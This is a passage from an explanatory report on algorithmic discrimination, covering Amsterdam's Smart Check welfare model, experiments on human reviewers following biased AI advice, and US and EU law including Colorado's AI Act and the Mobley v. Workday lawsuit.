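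Amsterdam then went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, was uncomfortable with this. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Van der Vliet already believed the caseworkers were biased, because the Participation Council had always said that the existing process discriminated too.

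### Why did Smart Check fail?

The results don't seem to come from the model simply copying bias in the old records. Caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often, while the original model did the opposite. The records may still have skewed the model in other ways, because they covered only people the city had chosen to investigate and the label was partly a matter of opinion. To find out, the city would have had to investigate a random sample of applicants.

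Another possible cause is the small number of cases. Dividing 3,400 records by nationality, sex and parenthood leaves few in each group. The pilot was smaller still, and Lighthouse Reports does not give a margin of error for the 22% gap between women and men. If the model wrongly flagged 98 of 800 women and 80 of 800 men, for example, the gap would also be 22%. A gap that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time even if the model treated the sexes alike. With twice as many false alarms in each group, it would occur less than 4% of the time. Part of the reversal could therefore be due to chance, though the city was right not to assume so while the model was affecting real applicants.

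There is better evidence that the training data did not resemble the applications the model scored. In data where half the cases deserve investigation, a well-calibrated score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that a case deserves it. If only 7% of new applications deserved investigation and nothing else had changed, the same score would mean about a 9% chance. A threshold that looked sensible in training would then flag far too many people. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations, but this problem doesn't explain why the bias changed direction.

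Reweighting may explain part of that change. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested the method on 3,000 simulated datasets with accurate labels. In one setting, a fifth of the people belonged to a group with a base rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the two groups' false negative rates, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the smaller group, about 82 more for every 10,000 members. The model's overall accuracy hardly changed.

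The study shows how reweighting moves flags away from the group with the higher recorded base rate, though it doesn't examine Amsterdam. If Western and non-Western applicants differed less in the pilot than in the training data, the same correction could have gone too far, which would help explain the result for Dutch applicants. It explains the result for women less well, because the city did not reweight by sex.

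Critics such as de Zwart conclude more broadly that cities shouldn't use software to judge welfare applicants at all. The Participation Council's 3% figure supports their view to some extent. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a good model catches 24 of them while wrongly flagging only 5% of the honest applicants. It would still flag about 49 honest people, twice as many as the fraudsters it caught. But the same arithmetic applies to caseworkers, and Smart Check was also meant to detect honest mistakes, which are presumably more common than fraud.

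The pilot shows that a system can pass a careful bias test and then fail on the next group of applicants. It doesn't prove that every such model must fail, but even a more accurate one would not have resolved the council's objection that profiling applicants violates their rights. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate applicants again. De Zwart suggested that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

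Amsterdam's openness made these findings possible, though its records had gaps. When the city reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases.

### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

According to the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether an application flagged by Smart Check deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. The city also wrote instructions and planned training to stop staff from trusting the model too much. Many organisations promise similar human review, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

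Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct biased advice about whom to interview. They recruited 575 people in the United States through an online platform and got usable data from 528. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick either two white candidates and one non-white, or the reverse.

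Participants did the first task without advice. In the other three, they saw recommendations that they thought came from an AI system. Some favoured neither group, some favoured one group about as strongly as three real language models had favoured white candidates, and some included only candidates from one group. The jobs were either well paid, such as nurse practitioner, or badly paid, such as housekeeper.

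The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates, based on 1,526 completed tasks.

| What the AI recommended | Well-paid jobs | Badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

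When the advice was moderately biased, participants' choices were about as biased as the advice. They resisted extremely biased advice slightly, but still followed it most of the time. Even people who called the recommendations poor were 45% less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates.

People seem to notice some biases more easily than others. Participants who considered the advice unimportant hardly changed their choices when extreme advice matched a common stereotype, such as by favoring white men for well-paid jobs. When equally extreme advice went against the stereotype, their choices changed by 49% on average. Wilson told HR Dive that people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases unless the bias was obvious.

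Participants in the experiment probably followed the computer's advice more often than they would in a real job. The candidates were equally good, so following the advice was a reasonable way to break a tie. Most participants were not recruiters, and they had about a minute per qualified CV. The results don't show that people would choose a clearly worse candidate on a computer's recommendation. But close calls are common in hiring, so a bias that affects only those decisions can still exclude many people.

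### Professionals who were warned about the bias

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes a larger experiment, for which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources or banking from Italy and Germany.

The "applicants" were real people who had already completed a task. In the hiring version, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the lending version, they received money that tripled in value and decided how much to return. The professionals then chose between two applicants at a time, 12 times. Their pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed, so bad choices could cost them money.

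The researchers split the professionals into three groups. One had no AI, one had a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and one had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Both groups with an AI saw how much weight it gave each characteristic. The researchers also told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as often as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

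They followed the AI much less often than Wilson's participants did. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time. The generic AI still changed who won overall, because a weak influence adds up when it is always in the same direction.

The professionals who said beforehand that they preferred men or Germans were also more likely to choose them, and this effect was about equally strong with a fair AI, a generic one or none. The advice therefore influenced choices without replacing people's existing biases. Human reviewers can let a biased program's discrimination through and can also add bias to a fair program's results.

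In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also said they rarely learned whether their decisions had been right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the software.

### A public employment agency in Barcelona

Evidence from real workplaces is harder to interpret. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) studied Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, where staff search for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue and then choose whom to recommend to employers. The data covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022.

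Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a significant difference. But the shortlists show gaps for better-paid and full-time jobs:

| Vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
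| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

A person chose every shortlist, so human involvement did not prevent these gaps and may have caused some of them. The platform lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or search terms they used, or why they rejected someone. The agency also didn't know how TalentClue ranks people or who was missing from its search results. The data doesn't include candidates' experience or qualifications, and sex is missing from 24% of the records. Galdón-Clavell therefore can't tell how much of the gaps came from the software, the staff or differences between the candidates.

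The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates for both sexes fell by about half in the same period, so the smaller gap may not mean the agency became fairer. An audit's results would still have differed greatly between the two years.

### Why reviewers miss discrimination

A reviewer normally sees one case at a time, but indirect discrimination only becomes visible across many cases. The CV-screening software in the earlier example rejected 70% of women but only 60% of men, mainly because of career breaks. Each rejection has a plausible reason, and a recruiter who reads 20 rejected CVs is unlikely to notice the difference. The recruiter may not see the rejected CVs at all. In Barcelona, staff saw only the candidates the platform returned.

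Reviewers also have good reasons to defer to a score. It is quick and looks objective, and a person who overrules it may have to explain why. Even experts can defer in this way. In the health-care study by Obermeyer and colleagues, doctors could use their own judgement about whom to enrol, but they corrected very little of the algorithm's bias.

Encouraging people to overrule the software more often would not necessarily help, because they may overrule it more for one group than for another. Suppose a fair program reviews 100 men and 100 women who are equally qualified, and recommends 50 of each. If a manager overrules five of the recommendations for men and 20 of those for women, 45 men and 30 women remain. The impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.67, but an audit of the program alone would not detect the change.

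### What makes human review more useful

Warnings and training are the easiest measures, but the evidence for them is weak. Before choosing candidates, some of Wilson's participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with ideas such as high or low status. Those who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. In the European experiment, the generic AI influenced the professionals even though they knew it could lead them to discriminate.

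Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that reviewers overrule the software for reasons it can't assess, such as an applicant's unusual circumstances, and that the organisation check these overrides for bias. For the manager above, this would mean recording the reason for every override and comparing the numbers for men and women each month. The researchers also recommend that reviewers find out how their decisions turned out. These proposals came from interviews and workshops, and the experiment did not test them.

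Reviewers could also make their own judgement before they see the score. Wilson's participants chose both groups about equally often when they had no advice, so a first judgement could show how much the software changes reviewers' minds. The experiment did not test whether people would keep their first judgement after seeing the advice. Reading every file first would use up most of the time the software saves, but an employer could do this for a random sample. The sample should include people the software rejected, because otherwise reviewers would not see its worst mistakes.

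Someone also has to check the results across all cases and be able to stop the system. In Amsterdam, three employees handled each flagged case in turn, but the project team found the bias by comparing how often the model was wrong about each group. The team had the data because it had planned the comparison before the pilot began, and Groot Wassink had the authority to act on the result.

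## What does the law require, and who is liable?

Amsterdam chose to stop Smart Check after testing it, but other organisations may keep a biased system, or never test theirs, unless the law makes them act. In the United States and Europe, people harmed by software rely mainly on general discrimination law. The newer AI laws mostly add duties to keep records, inform people and check systems before use.

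### Two tests for a neutral rule

The CV-screening software in the earlier example passed on 40% of men's applications and 30% of women's, mainly because it marked down career breaks. If the rejected women sued in an American court, their disparate-impact claim would have three steps:

1. The women show a significant disparity, identify the practice behind it, and show that the practice caused it. Here they would point to the impact ratio of 0.75 and the penalty for career breaks.
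2. The employer then has to prove that the practice is "job related" and consistent with "business necessity". It might show that people with recent experience make fewer serious mistakes.
3. The women can still win if they show that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. Without the penalty, the software passed on 38% of women and 40% of men. If that version picks good workers about as well, it is such an alternative.

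Age claims are harder to win. The employer only has to prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less harmful alternative existed. Two federal appeals courts have also held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute.

European Union law has much the same test as Britain's Equality Act. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest indirect discrimination, the defendant has to prove that the rule serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. For example, an electricity company in Bulgaria put its meters in a mainly Roma district six or seven metres above the ground to stop tampering, so residents could not read them. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but told the Bulgarian court to consider whether the company could have prevented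 fraud in a less harmful way. A fraud model that treats a whole postcode as suspicious would raise a similar question.

In Europe the defendant has to address less discriminatory alternatives as part of its defence, while in the United States the claimant usually has to prove that one exists. The difference matters more for software than it did for Duke Power's diploma requirement, because claimants rarely have the data to train a better model.

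EU directives prohibit discrimination based on age, disability, religion or sexual orientation at work but not in lending or housing, though many member states' own laws go further.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies, through Executive Order 14281, to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to start removing the doctrine from their regulations, and several have done so.

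| Measure | Status | What people can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14281 | In force since April 2025 | The statutes, which an order can't repeal |
| Justice Department rule on federally funded bodies | Final since December 2025 | Claims of intentional discrimination |
| Consumer credit rule | In force since 21 July 2026 | Claims of intentional discrimination, housing law for mortgages, state law |
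| Housing department rule | Proposed in January 2026 | Private lawsuits under the Fair Housing Act |

The December 2025 rule may have the largest practical effect, because private lawsuits can't replace the government enforcement it ended. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. Until the rule, the Justice Department's Title VI regulations also banned practices with a discriminatory effect, including in the police forces, courts and prisons it funds. Only the government could enforce that ban, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private people can't sue under such regulations. Someone who thinks patrol software unfairly targets their neighbourhood now has to look for evidence of intent or rely on state law.

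The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, so tenants could still sue even if the housing department deleted its regulation. The Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows such claims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which wrote the new credit rule, says the statute doesn't, but judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law.

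In employment, Congress wrote the three steps into Title VII, the main statute, in 1991, and they still apply despite the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026. However, workers have lost the help of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). In 2024 the agency supported a job applicant's case against the software company Workday and cited its own guidance on bias in hiring software. It later deleted that guidance, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports. In September 2025 the agency told its staff to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact. Workers can still sue, but they have to pay for the investigation themselves.

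States can still enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state had alleged that Earnest's model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at each applicant's college, and that the company had not tested the model for this effect.

### Does preventing disparities force developers to discriminate?

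The Justice Department (2026) says that a law requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It argues, as Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, that a developer who is liable whenever groups get different results will adjust the outputs until the results match, which means treating people differently by race or sex. According to an executive order of December 2025, such laws also force models to produce "false results".

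Civil-rights groups reply that without disparate impact, no legal doctrine covers unintentional bias. A model has no motives, and it can be biased even if the people who trained it meant well.

The possibility of less discriminatory alternatives weakens the Justice Department's argument. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained their hospital model to predict illness instead of cost, it selected many more Black patients without using race and was better at finding the sick. A duty to look for changes like that doesn't force anyone to discriminate.

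The argument is much stronger where no such alternative exists. If a lender has tried every alternative and its best model still approves fewer people from one group, disparate-impact law lets it keep that model if it can justify it. But a cautious lender may not want to risk a lawsuit, and could avoid one by giving the disadvantaged group a lower cut-off, which would be the kind of discrimination the Justice Department describes. American lenders seem to have made the opposite mistake, though, since many hide racial data from their own model builders.

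The difficult case is when a developer searches among many similar models and picks one partly because of its racial results, though that model scores everyone by the same formula. The closest Supreme Court precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. Those who had passed, nearly all of them white, sued and won. But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to every race. Comparing models before launch looks more like designing a test than discarding its results, since no applicant has yet earned anything. The Court has not ruled on this for software.

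The civil-rights groups are largely right about race and sex under federal law. In the case against Workday, the judge dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims early because the applicant had no specific facts about intent, but let the disparate-impact claims continue. Disability law is an exception because it separately bans selection criteria that screen out disabled people without a good reason.

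The equal-protection objection is therefore a good reason not to require equal results, but it is not a good reason to abolish a test of whether a company could have done the same job with less harm.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's first AI law, passed in May 2024, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unintended disparities. It did not require equal results. Deployers also had to assess each system's impact, run a risk management programme, and tell people when a system helped make an important decision about them. The governor signed the law with reservations, and the legislature later postponed it to 30 June 2026.

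On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law. According to Cooper and colleagues, xAI argued that the law compelled speech, regulated businesses outside Colorado, was too vague, and violated equal protection. The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. It argued that the law compelled discrimination and objected to an exemption for systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department said the exemption authorised companies to discriminate deliberately.

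Three days later the court suspended enforcement, with the agreement of Colorado's attorney general. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination never took effect. The legislature also removed the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that had wanted a stronger law.

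The law replacing the Colorado AI Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mainly requires companies to disclose information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* summarizes the duties. Developers have to tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, and what its known limits are. Deployers have to announce that they use the system. If someone gets a bad result, such as a refusal or much worse terms, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. The person can then correct wrong facts and ask for a human review, as far as this is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must not simply defer to the software.

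These rights could help someone a lender refused because of a mistake in their file. They are much less useful against indirect discrimination, because the explanation and the review cover only that person's decision, not how the system treated anyone else.

Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies. When software contributes to a breach, the new act divides liability between the developer and the deployer (the company using the software) according to each one's share of the fault. If a court awarded a rejected applicant $100,000 and found the developer 70% responsible, the developer would owe $70,000. A developer generally isn't liable if the deployer used the system for something outside its documented purpose. Neither company can use a contract to shift its own liability for discrimination to the other. This liability should give developers a reason to test their products, even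 though the act no longer requires them to.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and he may have to wait. The April order by the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gives xAI 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction. The suspension also covers the replacement law. It protects companies from penalties for anything they do until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Companies may therefore be able to ignore the new duties for some time after they take effect on 1 January without a penalty from the state. EPIC notes that the replacement dropped many of the provisions xAI objected to, which may leave the court with little to decide.

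The rules were still in draft in October 2026. The attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise was not binding, and asked for at least 12 months to comply. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

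### California, Illinois and Connecticut

Since October 2025, California's civil-rights regulations have explicitly applied existing employment discrimination law to automated systems. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. When judging a claim, a court can consider whether a company tested for bias and how well it did so.

California's privacy regulations add duties from 1 January 2027 for larger businesses whose software makes important decisions without real human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California requires a more detailed notice than Colorado does before a business uses the software. The notice must explain what personal information affects the output and what happens to people who opt out. Businesses must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

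An employer doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it uses the software only to assess how well applicants could do the job, and the software does this without unlawful discrimination. An employer relying on this exception presumably needs evidence that its software doesn't discriminate, so the exception may lead to more testing than the opt-out rule does.

Illinois law comes closest to the duty that Colorado dropped, but it covers only employment. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers or applicants, even unintentionally. They also may not use postcodes as a proxy for a protected characteristic, and they must tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion. The ban on postcodes would achieve little by itself, but the ban on discriminatory effects also covers other proxies. People can complain to the state's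 human rights department and then sue.

Since 1 October 2026, a Connecticut law known as SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any state. That seems exaggerated, because employers could rarely escape liability by blaming their software even before it, but the law does settle the point without a lawsuit. Connecticut employers that give official notice of mass layoffs must now also state whether AI played a part.

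### What the EU will require from December 2027

The EU's AI Act requires companies to look for discrimination before anyone complains, an approach that Colorado abandoned. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits were due to take effect in August 2026, but the amendment that added Article 4a postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Most of the duties fall on developers. Their training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system will score, and as free of errors as possible. They must examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable steps to prevent and reduce them. If a system keeps learning after its release, they must also deal with feedback loops. Their technical documentation must cover potentially discriminatory impacts and include signed test reports, which regulators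 can demand to see.

The requirement for representative data alone would not have prevented several of the failures described earlier. The hospital algorithm's records represented its patients well, but its label was wrong. Developers must also examine the data for bias, which could reveal such a problem if they check what the label measures.

Developers must also build systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, and ignore or reverse an output. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people that it helps make decisions about them. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

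Some deployers have to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a system. The assessment describes who will be affected, how they could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that score consumers' credit or price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to do an assessment, even though its hiring software is high-risk.

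A deployer can take on the developer's duties without building anything. If an employer screens CVs with a general chatbot whose maker did not intend it for that use, the Act treats the employer as the provider of a high-risk system. The employer then needs the same data checks and documentation as a specialist company, and will struggle to produce them for a model someone else trained.

A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). But systems on the market before the deadline are mostly exempt until their developers significantly change their design, so job applicants may be assessed by older software without these protections for years.

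The Act also doesn't entitle a rejected applicant to compensation. They have to claim it under discrimination law, usually from the employer or lender who made the decision. In 2025 the Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability. The EU's new product liability rules, which countries must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software but provide no compensation for discrimination alone. So in Europe, too, claiming against the developer is harder than claiming against the deployer, unless the developer provides the service itself, as Meta did in the Dutch and French cases.

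### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether job applicants can hold the developer of hiring software liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and says that every employer rejected him. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) describes one application that he sent at 12:55 a.m. and that was rejected less than an hour later. In 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers.

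American employment statutes define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated hiring tasks to its software, such as rejecting candidates or moving them forward. Otherwise, she reasoned, companies could escape liability by handing these decisions to someone else. She rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not claimed that it finds jobs for people.

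The agent theory does not cover software that only applies criteria the employer chose, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). If Workday's software did only that, Workday would be no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer used to sort applicants by age. Mobley therefore has to show that the software did some of the judging. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares a CV with the job advert and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that this rating was not a recommendation, but Lin thought a "low" score could count as being denied a recommendation.

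That order, from May 2025, let Mobley invite others to join his age claim. It covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Workday objected that employers can switch the features on or off, and that applicants' qualifications differ too much to judge them together. Lin answered that they all raised the same question, whether the system puts people over 40 at a disadvantage. They would not have to prove they deserved a job to seek an end to the practice, because losing the chance to compete equally is itself an injury, though qualifications might still matter for compensation.

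#### Who has the evidence?

On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge made the case harder to prove by ruling on the applicants' request for Workday's own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge considered the test data protected by lawyer-client privilege, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the purpose was legal advice. The applicants had argued that privilege protects conversations with lawyers, not facts, and that Workday had waived it by advertising its tests in an "AI Fact Sheet". The judge held that mentioning the tests was not enough to waive the privilege.

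The ruling has a sensible purpose, because a company that must hand every bad result to its opponents may choose not to test. But it also lets a company tell customers that it tests for bias while withholding the results from people who say it harmed them. The EU's documentation duty avoids part of this problem because regulators can see the test reports.

The magistrate judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' records of applicants, because Workday had no right to obtain them on demand, although some customers had already told Mobley's lawyers to ask Workday for them. The applicants did get documents about the make-up of Workday's workforce, because the company uses the same tools to hire.

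#### California law and signs of illness

On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that the applicants could also sue under California's discrimination law, wherever they live, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the software from its headquarters in the state. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that under this law an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring, so the applicants don't first have to prove that each employer broke the law.

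Lin also let one applicant add to the complaint an argument that the software penalises signs of illness, such as medical leave or gaps in employment, which would make these inputs proxies for disability. Allowing the argument doesn't establish that the software does this. A new claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants failed because nobody had asked permission to add it.

Workday says the claims are false. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it said its software doesn't make hiring decisions and "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Leaving out protected traits would not rule out indirect discrimination. Workday also said it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they don't harm protected groups, but the applicants can't see those tests.

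#### The dispute over suing together

In September 2026 the applicants asked the court to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined, and that the applicants' own expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't include it.

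The missing age data seriously weakens the case, but it is missing partly because of who holds the records. In 2025, Lin suggested that graduation years could be used in place of age when deciding whom to notify. An expert could perhaps also use them to estimate applicants' ages, if the applicants can get them.

Workday also points out that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most job applications fail anyway. Suppose a feature cut older applicants' chance of an interview from 5% to 3%. Someone who applied for 20 jobs could easily get no interviews in either case. Detecting the difference would require comparing interview rates for thousands of applicants with and without the feature.

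Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members would have to pursue their claims separately, and few people could afford to analyse a hiring system over one rejected application. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.
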